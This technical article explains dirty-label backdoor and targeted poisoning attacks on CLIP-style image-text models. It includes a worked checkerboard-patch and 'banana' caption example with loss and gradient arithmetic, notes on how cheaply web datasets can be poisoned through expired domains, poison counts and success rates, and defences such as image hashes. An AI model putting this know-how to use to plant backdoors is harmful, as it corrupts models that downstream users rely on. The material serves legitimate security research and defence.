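# Dirty-label backdoor attacks and trigger patches in image-text models

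## Image-text models, false labels and backdoors

An image-text model is a machine-learning model that learns from images paired with text, most often photographs and their captions from web pages. Some of these models match pictures with descriptions, and others write captions or answer questions about a picture. Both kinds learn what pictures show from the paired text, so an attacker who gets false captions into the training data can influence what they learn.

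In a dirty-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds to the training data a few images that carry a small fixed pattern, called the trigger patch, and pairs them with false captions. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains the patch, the model outputs the label or text the attacker chose, called the target.

### Models that match and models that write

The best-known matching model is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of a picture and its own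 caption are close together, while those of mismatched pictures and captions are further apart.

A simplified example, with embeddings of two numbers instead of hundreds, shows how such a model labels a picture. A photograph of a cat has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The text encoder gives (1, 0) for "a photo of a cat", (0, 1) for "a photo of a dog" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "a photo of a bus". CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. All four embeddings here have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. This is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 for the cat, 0.6 for the dog and 0 for the bus, so the model labels the photograph "cat". To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a factor that it learned in training and normalises the results with a softmax. With a factor of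 10, the cat gets about 88%, the dog 12% and the bus almost nothing.

This procedure is called zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the class description whose embedding is closest to the image's. A user can change the list of classes by typing new sentences, without retraining the model. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. An attacker would want to change the image's embedding. If a patch on the cat photograph moved its embedding from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), the model would answer "dog", even though the class descriptions had not changed.

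Models that write text are built differently. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on them, describes three parts: a vision encoder that extracts features from the image, a projector that converts those features into input for a language model, and the language model itself, which combines them with the user's question and writes an answer piece by piece. Developers usually fine-tune such a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) with triplets of an image, an instruction and a response. The attacker's target output can therefore be a whole sentence, a refusal to answer, or an advertisement appended to an otherwise correct reply.

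### What counts as a backdoor

Backdoor attacks predate CLIP. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a detector that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the stop signs in training images and changed the label to "speed limit". They trained a separate detector for each pattern, and all three classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on unmarked signs averaged 90.0% for a detector trained on unaltered data, and 89.3% (square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower) for the poisoned ones. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

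A backdoor is an association between a trigger and a target that an attacker has trained into a model and that has no visible effect until the trigger appears. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) say that a successful attack must have a working trigger and leave performance on ordinary inputs about the same. They also argue that the trigger is just another feature in the data. A model can learn to connect a red square with "dog" in the same way it learns to connect cat ears with "cat". In one of their experiments, pictures of hats pasted onto ImageNet's cat images became a working trigger for "cat". Tennis balls already act as a trigger for "tennis ball" in ImageNet without any attacker.

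Targeted poisoning is easy to confuse with a backdoor attack. It also corrupts the training data, but it makes the model misclassify one chosen image and uses no trigger patch. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) give the example of an attacker who wants a particular picture classified as "basketball" and adds copies of it to the training data with captions about basketball. A backdoor can affect more images because the attacker can put the patch on any image.

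To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the training data alone and searches for a small change to the input that makes a model without a backdoor err. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as exploiting bugs in non-malicious models. Other researchers had designed stickers that made such a network misread a stop sign, but the pattern on the stickers had to suit the network's existing weaknesses. In the backdoor attack that Gu and colleagues studied, the sticker can be a plain yellow square, because the network has learned during training to misread signs that carry it.

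### True labels, false labels and how to measure success

The traffic-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because its poisoned images carry false labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels or captions stay true. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a clean-label method because false labels are easy to notice. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000 and ranked all the images by how badly their labels fitted, according to a classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples. They found about 20 of the poisoned images, visibly mislabelled, among the 300 or so worst fits.

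Simply patching correctly labelled images does not work well. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one class, even with 25% poisoning. The model could recognise those images from their ordinary content and had little need to learn the patch. They therefore distorted the images slightly, so that a person still saw the right object but the model had difficulty recognising it and relied on the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data than dirty-label ones and succeed less often. *CBV* (2026) extends the clean-label approach to models that write text.

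The poison rate is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the total number of training pairs, so 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million make a rate of 0.01%. Rates can mislead when datasets differ in size, because 1% of CLIP's training data would be 4 million pairs, while 1% of a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples is 200.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants it to match the accuracy of a model without the backdoor, because a user who tests a model before adopting it will see only this number.

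The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model outputs the target class. Turner and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to that class, while the formula in a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes every test image. With ten equally common classes, a perfect model that ignored the patch would score 0% by the first definition and 10% by the second. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the gap is only 0.1 percentage points. Targeted poisoning has only one test image per attack, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the share that misclassified the chosen image.

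### From class labels to captions

Carlini and Terzis extended backdoor attacks to CLIP-style training in 2021. They followed the method of *BadNets*, adding a checkerboard patch to assorted images, but replaced the class label with captions about the target. They said this required no new technical ideas. The attacker has somewhat less control than in *BadNets*, because a caption only influences an image's embedding, whereas a class label specifies the output a classifier is trained to produce.

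The result was alarming because image-text models train on web-scraped captions, which no human reviews before training. ImageNet, by contrast, cost an estimated several million dollars to label, and each picture had to show one of its 1,000 kinds of object. Carlini and Terzis also found that attacks could succeed at poison rates far below the roughly 1% typical of earlier clean-label attacks.

### Two kinds of attacker

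Published attacks differ in how much power they grant the attacker, and a result for a powerful attacker says little about a weak one.

Carlini and Terzis assume an attacker who can only inject a small number of examples into a dataset that others will train on. *CBV* assumes an attacker who publishes a complete poisoned dataset on a public repository and does not know the victim's model or training procedure. In both threat models, the victim trains the model honestly and still ends up with a backdoor.

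In the second threat model, the attacker also controls the training and publishes the finished model. In 2017, Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads a pretrained one. The attacker can change any training setting or write the network's weights by hand. Adapting the downloaded model to a new task does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a poisoned US sign detector on clean Swedish signs, the new detector scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

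*BackdoorVLM* writes the total error that training minimises as L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor, where the first term measures mistakes on honest examples and the second measures failures to produce the attacker's target output on poisoned ones. An attacker who only adds data has to accept the victim's ordinary error measure in both terms, with λ = 1. An attacker who controls training can choose λ and design the second term freely, for instance to protect clean accuracy while the backdoor forms. A victim of poisoned data still has that data and can search it, whereas someone who downloads a poisoned model may have only the weights.

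### Why captioned web data is exposed

An attacker who only adds data has several ways to get it into a large image-text dataset because of how these datasets are built. One of the largest public ones, DataComp CommonPool, has 12.8 billion pairs. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was made. The curators took image addresses and alt-text, which websites attach to images for accessibility, from a web archive and used the alt-text as captions. Automatic filters then removed explicit material and duplicates. At that size, nobody annotates every sample by hand. Hong and colleagues count 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets.

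Many of the captions are wrong even without an attack. *FineViT* (2026), a project on image encoders, notes that the image-text pairs in LAION-400M, an older web dataset, are frequently misaligned and that the texts are often brief. Large models cope with such random errors because the errors differ from one another, whereas poisoned pairs all repeat the same error.

For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, many datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name lapses, someone else can acquire it and serve a different image at the same address. The caption in the list stays the same, so a caption that was once true can become false.

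Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this exposure in ten datasets. They concluded that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 41,000 pictures, or the same share of COYO-700M, a similar collection. Their training experiment, on a private copy of the data, tested targeted poisoning rather than a trigger-patch backdoor. Replacing 1,000 images made a CLIP-type model misread a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. The researchers did not poison any public dataset, and they found no signs of earlier attacks of this kind in the two datasets they checked.

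Carlini and colleagues proposed that datasets publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now do so, and the most popular download tool can check the hashes. *DataComp* (2023) lists a hash for each image with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning". LAION (2024), the organisation behind LAION-400M, responded to the study in early 2023 by computing hashes for its larger collection, LAION-5B. It relies on them in Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned successor, which has 5.5 billion pairs.

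Checking hashes catches swapped pictures, but it also rejects pictures that websites have resized or re-encoded for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. A matching hash also shows only that the picture is the one the curators collected, so a poisoned image-text pair that was already online at that time passes the check.

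The captions have changed more than the links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-written captions as standard in training data for models that generate pictures from text. *FineViT* also uses them to train an image encoder, replacing every raw web caption. If the captioning model describes a poisoned image correctly, the attacker's false caption disappears and only the patch remains, which should weaken a dirty-label attack that depends on web captions. Developers who rewrite their captions then need to be able to trust the captioning model, which is itself an image-text model and can have its own backdoor.

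## A wrong-caption example, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a CLIP-type model to label any picture containing a small checkerboard as a banana. The attacker collects 300 photographs, 100 each of dogs, cars and churches, and pastes the same 16×16-pixel checkerboard into the upper left corner of each. The attacker then replaces every true caption with one about bananas. A photograph of a brown dog on a beach might now have the caption "a ripe banana on a kitchen table".

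The sizes in this example come from the 2021 experiments of Carlini and Terzis, who used a checkerboard of these dimensions on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned web images. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, chose "banana" as the target when they poisoned models of their own to test a repair method. As a formula, the poisoned set is

P = {(xᵢ ⊕ b, cᵢ) : i = 1, …, 300}

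where xᵢ is an ordinary photograph, ⊕ b means pasting the patch b onto it, and cᵢ is a caption about bananas. The victim trains on X ∪ P, the honest pairs X together with the poisoned ones.

Carlini and Terzis found captions for their backdoor attacks by searching the training data for sentences that contained the target's name. A search for "basketball" also returns poor matches, such as a caption about a hoop with no net on the side of a rural home, but enough of the captions fit that the attack works. Bansal and colleagues used stock sentences such as "a photo of a banana". *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned pairs, still describes it as standard practice to insert the target's name into template sentences.

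The attacker changes very little. The model takes images of 224×224 pixels, and the patch covers 256 of those 50,176 pixels, or 0.51%. With 300 poisoned pairs, the poison rate is 0.01%. Each random training batch of 1,024 pairs contains 0.1 poisoned pairs on average, and about nine batches in ten contain none. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs (passes through the whole dataset), so the model processed 90 million pairs, counting repeats, of which 9,000 were poisoned.

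### The loss on one poisoned pair

Contrastive training gives the model a matching exercise on each batch. For every image, the model has to pick out the right caption from all the captions in the batch, and for every caption it has to pick out the right image. Write u for the embedding of an image and t₁, …, t_N for the embeddings of the N captions, all of length 1, and let t₊ be the embedding of the caption that came with the image. The loss for that image is

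ℓ = −log [ exp(u·t₊ / τ) / Σₖ exp(u·tₖ / τ) ]

The dot product u·t is the cosine similarity. The temperature τ controls how sharply the model separates similar scores, and dividing by it is the same as multiplying by the learned factor in zero-shot classification. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the caption paired with the image, so the loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1 and grows as it falls. CLIP's full loss averages this quantity over all the images in the batch, together with the equivalent loss for each caption, which uses the probability that the model gives to the image paired with it.

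This example uses a toy batch of four image-text pairs, with illustrative similarities and a temperature of 0.1. One pair is the patched dog picture with its banana caption. The other three are correctly matched pairs with captions about a dog, a car and a church. Before the model has learned anything about the patch, it treats the patched picture as a picture of a dog. The picture's embedding has a similarity of 0.3 to the dog caption and 0.1 to each of the other three captions, including its own.

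| Caption in the batch | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (the patched dog's own) | 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.7 | 0.993 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.711 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Church | 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

To get the first probability, we divide each similarity by 0.1 and exponentiate. The dog caption gives e³ ≈ 20.09 and the other three give e¹ ≈ 2.72 each, for a total of 28.24. The banana caption's share is 2.72 / 28.24 ≈ 0.096, and the loss is −log 0.096 ≈ 2.34. The model gives the highest probability to the dog caption, which correctly describes the picture, but the training data pairs the picture with the banana caption.

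If training raises the banana caption's similarity to 0.7 and leaves the others at 0.1, the banana term becomes e⁷ ≈ 1,097 and its share rises to 0.993. The loss falls to 0.007.

Real training uses a lower temperature and many more captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that CLIP's temperature is 0.01 by the end of its training. At that temperature, the patched dog's initial loss would be about 20 instead of 2.34, because a gap of 0.2 between two similarities is multiplied by 100 instead of 10. The low temperature also compensates for the larger batch. With 1,023 competing captions at similarity 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1, even a similarity of 0.7 would give the banana caption a probability of only 28%, but at a temperature of 0.01 it would get practically all of the probability.

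### What the gradient does to the embedding

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the embedding would increase the loss fastest. Training moves the other way. If pₖ is the probability of caption k, the gradient on the image embedding is

∂ℓ/∂u = (1/τ) · (Σₖ pₖtₖ − t₊)

and the step that lowers the loss points along

(1/τ) · [(1 − p₊)t₊ − Σ pₖtₖ], with the second sum running over the wrong captions only.

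*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, a method for training on images alone, lists this expression for a loss of the same form. The first term pulls the image towards its own caption, and the pull is stronger when the model gives that caption a lower probability. The second pushes the image away from every other caption in proportion to that caption's probability. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) rearranges the formula so that the direction is the right caption minus a weighted average of the wrong ones.

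For the patched dog, the toy numbers give

9.04 t(banana) − 7.11 t(dog) − 0.96 t(car) − 0.96 t(church).

The step therefore moves the picture's embedding towards "banana" and, almost as strongly, away from "dog". Because the encoder rescales every embedding to length 1, the step turns the embedding from the "dog" direction towards the "banana" direction. Once the similarity to the banana caption reaches 0.7, the pull is only 0.07 and each push is about 0.02. The poisoned pair then has almost no influence on the model, and will regain it only if the correctly captioned pairs reverse its changes.

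This calculation doesn't depend on the caption being false, because the loss has no separate term for whether a caption is true. A correctly captioned photograph of a banana would produce the same forces if the model had misclassified it as a dog.

### Why the patch, and not the dog, comes to mean "banana"

The gradient gives the direction in which the embedding of the patched dog should move, but the encoder could move it that way by changing its response to dogs, to beaches, to the checkerboard, or to this one photograph. The outcome depends on how each of these changes affects the loss on all the other pairs.

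To simplify, we can treat the embedding of a poisoned picture as the sum of a part that comes from its content and a part that comes from the patch. In the same toy calculation, the step for a patched car is 9.04 towards "banana", 7.11 away from "car" and 0.96 away from each of "dog" and "church". The step for a patched church follows the same pattern. The patch part receives all three pictures' steps, which add up to a pull of 27.1 towards "banana" and a push of 9.0 away from each of "dog", "car" and "church". The part that comes from the dog receives only the dog's step, so its pull towards "banana" is a third as strong.

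The honest pairs then correct the dog part. Suppose 30,000 of the 3 million honest pictures show dogs. The attacker has added 100 more with banana captions, so about 0.3% of dog pictures have a false banana caption. Moving all dogs towards "banana" would lower the loss on those 100 pairs but raise it on the 30,000 honest ones. The honest pairs for cars and churches have the same effect. But all 300 pictures with the patch have banana captions. Ordinary photographs hardly ever have this checkerboard in the corner, so moving the patch part towards "banana" hardly raises the loss on the honest pairs.

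The encoder could also memorise each of the 300 photographs. That would take 300 separate changes, whereas a single response to the checkerboard lowers the loss on all of them. Memorisation would also be of little use to the attacker, who wants the patch to work on new pictures.

Two mathematical studies of simpler classifiers fit this account. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, modelled a trigger as a fixed shift added to the input and found that the most effective shift is in the direction in which clean examples become rare fastest. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger along it can be arbitrarily small and still work. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved a similar result for linear models with as many dimensions as modern datasets have.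 At a fixed trigger strength, the attack works best in the direction where the clean data vary least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract the trigger. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to separate two classes of small images with 5% of the data poisoned. Neither study covers contrastive training, but the reasoning about unopposed directions does not depend on the type of loss.

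In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues added meaningless but easily recognised markers to images and matching markers to their captions. They then used these pairs to fine-tune CLIP and to train a smaller model from scratch. Both models mainly learned the markers and neglected other information that the images and captions shared. This was not an attack, because the captions stayed true, but it shows how readily contrastive training leads models to rely on a simple feature that is enough to match the pairs.

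The separate "patch part" in the arithmetic has a counterpart inside some trained networks. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers whose triggers they already knew. They recorded how adding the trigger to a picture changed the network's internal activations, then averaged that change over many pictures to get one direction per model. In 33 models with working backdoors, adding this direction to the activations of clean pictures made the models assign 93.7% of them to the target class. When the researchers removed the direction from the weights, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Subtracting the direction from the activations of triggered pictures was less effective, restoring the correct label in 53.8% of cases. These classifiers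 had fixed labels and poison rates of 1% to 10%, far above the 0.01% in the banana example, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't prove that CLIP implements it in the same way.

### Why the captions vary

So far, only the image embedding has moved, and the captions have stayed fixed. But the loss depends only on the similarity between the two embeddings, so training can raise it equally well by moving the caption towards the image. In the toy batch, the step on the banana caption is 9.04 u, which pulls it towards the patched dog exactly as strongly as the dog is pulled towards the caption.

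The attacker wants training to change the image encoder rather than the text encoder. If the text encoder changed instead, the sentence "a ripe banana on a kitchen table" would end up close to pictures of dogs with checkerboards, but the image encoder would still treat those pictures as dogs. A user who later classified one of them using "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a banana" as the classes would get the right answer. Carlini and Terzis say this makes a contrastive model harder to poison than a classifier, whose labels are fixed.

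The solution is to use many different captions. To fit the 300 poisoned pairs by changing its text embeddings, the model would have to move the embeddings of 300 varied sentences about bananas. The correctly captioned data would also counteract this change, because some correct captions contain the word "banana" too. Conceptual Captions has at least 1,500 of these, since Bansal and colleagues used that many for a clean-label attack, and training on them keeps text about bananas close to pictures of bananas. A single change in how the image encoder responds to the patch lowers the loss on all 300 pairs, and the correctly captioned data doesn't counteract it.

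This argument about which change is easier is plausible and consistent with the success of the attacks, but Carlini and Terzis did not test it separately. Their ablation experiments vary the number of poisoned pairs, the patch, and the size of the model and dataset, but not the variety of the captions.

Text encoders can also carry backdoors. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that they could attack CLIP's text encoder. In *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), researchers built backdoors into the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. Replacing one Latin "o" in a prompt with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter made the model generate a scene the attacker had specified instead of the one described in the prompt. The researchers trained the encoder themselves with a loss designed for the purpose, so they did not have to influence which encoder learned the backdoor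 in someone else's training run.

### The same dog, with and without the patch

After training, a user sets up a zero-shot classifier with four descriptions: "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a car", "a photo of a church" and "a photo of a banana". The user gives it a dog photograph that was not in the training data.

Without the patch, the embedding has a similarity of 0.3 to the dog description and 0.1 to each of the others. These toy numbers are the same as before the poisoning took effect because the correctly captioned pairs have kept the dog part of the embedding in place. At a temperature of 0.1, the model gives "dog" a probability of 71% and "banana" just under 10%.

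The attacker then pastes the checkerboard into the corner of the same photograph. The other 99.5% of the pixels are unchanged, and a person still sees a dog. But the image encoder now adds its learned response to the patch, which raises the image's similarity to the banana description to 0.7. The other three descriptions have similarities of 0.1, so the model classifies the image as "banana" with 99.3% probability.

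*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) expresses the attacker's aim as an inequality, Sim(x_b, t′) ≫ Sim(x, t′). Whatever the picture shows, the version with the trigger (x_b) has to be far more similar to the target text t′ than the version without it (x). The trigger would therefore work as well on a photograph of a bicycle as on the dog, even though none of the 300 poisoned pairs contained a bicycle.

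The attack works in this toy example. With 300 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis reached a success rate of 50%, so in their experiments the push towards the target was often too weak to change the label.

### What researchers measured in real embeddings

Bansal and colleagues measured how far a trigger moves an image's embedding. They took 500 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, made a triggered copy of each, and computed the distance between the two embeddings as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, this is the square of the straight-line distance between them. It is 0 for identical embeddings and 2 for embeddings at right angles.

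In a model trained on clean data, the average distance between the embeddings of a picture and its triggered copy was 0.4, a cosine similarity of 0.8. The trigger disturbed the embedding somewhat, as any change to the picture would. In the poisoned model the distance was 1.62, a similarity of only 0.19, so the two embeddings had little in common.

This measurement used a Blended trigger instead of a patch. A Blended trigger mixes faint random noise into the whole picture (80% picture, 20% noise). The training data also contained 1,500 poisoned pairs instead of 300. A checkerboard that covers 0.51% of the picture would presumably disturb a clean model by less than 0.4. The poisoned model's figure shows how far a learned trigger can move an image, but not how far this patch would.

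The triggered pictures also formed their own cluster, at a distance of 1.5 from the clean photographs of bananas, which stayed among the other clean photographs. Both kinds of picture get the label "banana", but CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so two pictures can match the same caption without having similar embeddings. For example, if two image embeddings each have a similarity of 0.5 to the banana caption and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and their distance is exactly 1.5.

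The separation might matter to developers who use only the image encoder. They often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its embeddings of labelled pictures. A probe learns what bananas look like from photographs of real bananas, and the embeddings of triggered pictures are far from theirs. Carlini and Terzis found cases in which the zero-shot classifier was vulnerable and the linear probe was not, but did not explain why. The distance between the clusters is one possible reason. However, it does not reliably protect a probe. Bansal and colleagues trained one on an encoder poisoned with 1,500 patched images, and it still classified 89.8% of triggered pictures as the target.

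Carlini and Terzis measured the clustering, using a patch and a poison rate of 0.01%, as in the banana example. In their model, two ordinary pictures chosen at random had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while two random pictures that both carried the patch had a similarity of 0.78. The patch gave unrelated pictures, such as a dog and a church, similar embeddings.

### The backdoor z-score

This observation let Carlini and Terzis measure backdoors with less compute. Whether a given model's attack success rate is high or low depends partly on chance, so they had trained 32 models at each of three poison rates. Each model took roughly 100 hours of GPU time, for a total of almost 10,000 hours. Similarities between embeddings vary less from one model to the next, so they needed only eight models per setting for later comparisons.

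They called the new measure the backdoor z-score. It compares the similarity of triggered pictures with the similarity of ordinary ones, in units of the normal spread:

z = (mean similarity of triggered pairs − mean similarity of clean pairs) / standard deviation of the similarity of clean pairs

A "pair" here means two different pictures. A score near 0 means the patch brings pictures together no more than chance would, and a high score means the model groups pictures by the patch.

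The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, but Carlini and Terzis evidently divided by the standard deviation. They describe the gap between 0.1 and 0.78 as five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.68 / 5 = 0.136, and the variance, its square, is about 0.0185. Dividing the gap by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the scores they report for their largest model lie between 5.1 and 5.9.

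The z-score does not depend on the target label. It would be just as high if the patch moved all triggered pictures close to "bicycle" instead of "banana". Carlini and Terzis justify using it as a stand-in for attack success by showing that the more similar two images are, the more likely they are to share a label. This shows that triggered pictures get the same label as one another, but confirming that the label is the one the attacker chose requires a separate test with class descriptions.

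The misprint also spread to *Rickrolling the Artist*, which adapted the measure to text encoders and used the variance in both its formula and its explanation. Its z-scores are therefore on a different scale, and readers cannot compare them with the values of about 5 from Carlini and Terzis.

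## How many false captions are needed, and how false they must be

The banana example used 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million because Carlini and Terzis tested that number in 2021. Researchers have since reached much higher success rates with 300 pairs, and even with 75. It is still unclear how many pairs an attacker would need in a dataset of billions. The captions do not have to be false, but attacks with true captions need more pairs. In one test on a newer type of image encoder, attacks with true captions mostly failed.

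### The first measurements

Carlini and Terzis trained their CLIP models on Conceptual Captions with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, as the image encoder. They trained 32 models at each of three poison rates, which they give as 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%. The first is probably a misprint for 0.005%, because their graph starts at 150 poisoned pairs, and 0.0005% of the dataset's 3 million pairs is only 15.

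When 0.01% of the pairs, or 300, were poisoned, the attack success rate was 50%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary pictures, so testing them on such pictures would not have revealed the attack.

Triggered pictures already formed a tight cluster at this poison rate, but the attack succeeds only if a triggered picture is closer to the target's description than to any of the other 999 class descriptions.

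### Fewer pairs for a single picture

Targeted poisoning takes far fewer pairs. Carlini and Terzis picked a random picture and a random ImageNet class as its target, then added between 1 and 512 falsely captioned copies of the picture to the training data. With three copies among 3 million pairs, a poison rate of 0.0001%, the model classified the picture as the target class, out of 1,000 classes, in 40% of cases. They report that an attack on semi-supervised learning, in which most training pictures have no labels, requires a poison rate a thousand times higher.

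Targeted poisoning is easier because the picture the model has to misclassify is in the training data. The model processes the three copies 90 times over 30 epochs and only has to memorise them. A backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never processed, so the model must learn to respond to the patch whatever surrounds it. Carlini and Terzis add that CLIP-style models overfit more than ordinary classifiers, meaning their performance drops more from training data to new data.

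Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, used a poison rate a hundred times higher, 0.01%. The model misclassified the chosen picture in all four of their settings, covering two kinds of image encoder and three datasets. They apparently attacked one random picture in each setting, so each reported success rate of 100% is based on a single attack.

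### Higher success rates in later experiments

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP on Conceptual Captions with different numbers of poisoned pairs, each a patched picture with a false caption. The attack success rate was 95.3% with 75 poisoned pairs, 98.1% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reached 100% by poisoning 0.01% of their pairs, or about 230, since expired links had left them with only 2.3 million of the dataset's 3 million pairs. Their abstract describes attacks at 0.01% as almost perfect, which is true of their own ResNet-50 model but not of the 2021 experiments.

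The three studies used the same type of image encoder and (nearly) the same data, but their other settings differed.

| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at about 0.01% | 50% | 98.1% | 100% |
| False captions | Sentences from the training data | Stock sentences | Stock sentences |
| Target | Random ImageNet class | Banana | Banana |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 | 1,024 |
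| Epochs | 30 | 64 | 30 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW | AdamW |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights. Patch placement also differed, with Carlini and Terzis always using the upper left corner and Bansal and colleagues choosing a random position for each picture.

Small batches and long training may help explain the gap, but neither is necessary for a high success rate. CLIP's loss is an average over the batch, so a poisoned pair has eight times as much weight in a batch of 128 as in one of 1,024. With smaller batches and more epochs, Bansal and colleagues also made about 1.5 million updates to their model, compared with 88,000 for Carlini and Terzis. But Huang and colleagues kept the batch size and number of epochs from 2021 and still reached 100%.

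Repetition alone does not explain the gap either. With 75 poisoned pairs and 64 epochs, Bansal and colleagues' model processed 4,800 poisoned examples, counting repeats. Carlini and Terzis's models processed 9,000, but the attack on them succeeded much less often.

Both later studies use stock captions, a fixed target and AdamW, while the first uses none of these. The captions could matter a great deal. A stock caption such as "a photo of a banana" is almost the same sentence that a user types for zero-shot classification, so training on it moves triggered pictures straight towards the description used in the test. Sentences from the training data are more varied, and some fit the target poorly. Carlini and Terzis tried CLIP's own list of 80 test sentences for targeted poisoning, but for the backdoor they deliberately assumed an attacker who does not know how users will phrase the class descriptions.

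The attacks with stock sentences worked better in this comparison, which may count against the argument for varied captions. Perhaps the honest captions about bananas are enough to keep the text encoder from changing, which would make variety in the false captions less important.

The choice of target is another possible cause. Huang and colleagues chose "banana" partly because the word appears often in Conceptual Captions, whereas a random ImageNet class may hardly appear there. Models trained on so little data also recognise ImageNet classes poorly in general, with a clean accuracy of 17% to 19% in the two later studies. If a model has barely learned what the target's name means, its embedding of the false captions may lie far from its embedding of the class description.

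None of the three studies changed these settings one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. Another difference is that the 50% figure summarises 32 models, while the later studies appear to report one model per setting.

### Number or share

A larger dataset is harder to poison only if the attack's success depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, a larger dataset is no harder to poison, and a larger crawl may even give the attacker more places to put them.

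Khaddaj and colleagues offer a way to describe the effect of each additional example. They write g(k) for the model's average output on examples with some feature after training on exactly k examples that have it. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it noticeably improves the model's accuracy on that breed, while grass and sky are weak features. By the same measure, the trigger patch is a very strong feature whose effect soon levels off. Assuming a success rate of about 0 without poisoning, the results from Bansal and colleagues imply that the first 75 poisoned pairs added an average of 1.27 percentage points each, the next 225 added 0.013 each, and the last 1,200 added 0.0015 each.

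These figures come from a dataset of fixed size, in which the number and share of poisoned pairs rise together. To separate the two, Carlini and Terzis kept the number fixed, varied the dataset's size and measured the backdoor z-score. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score stayed nearly the same from 50,000 training pairs to 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed high up to a million training pairs but dropped at 2 million and 3 million.

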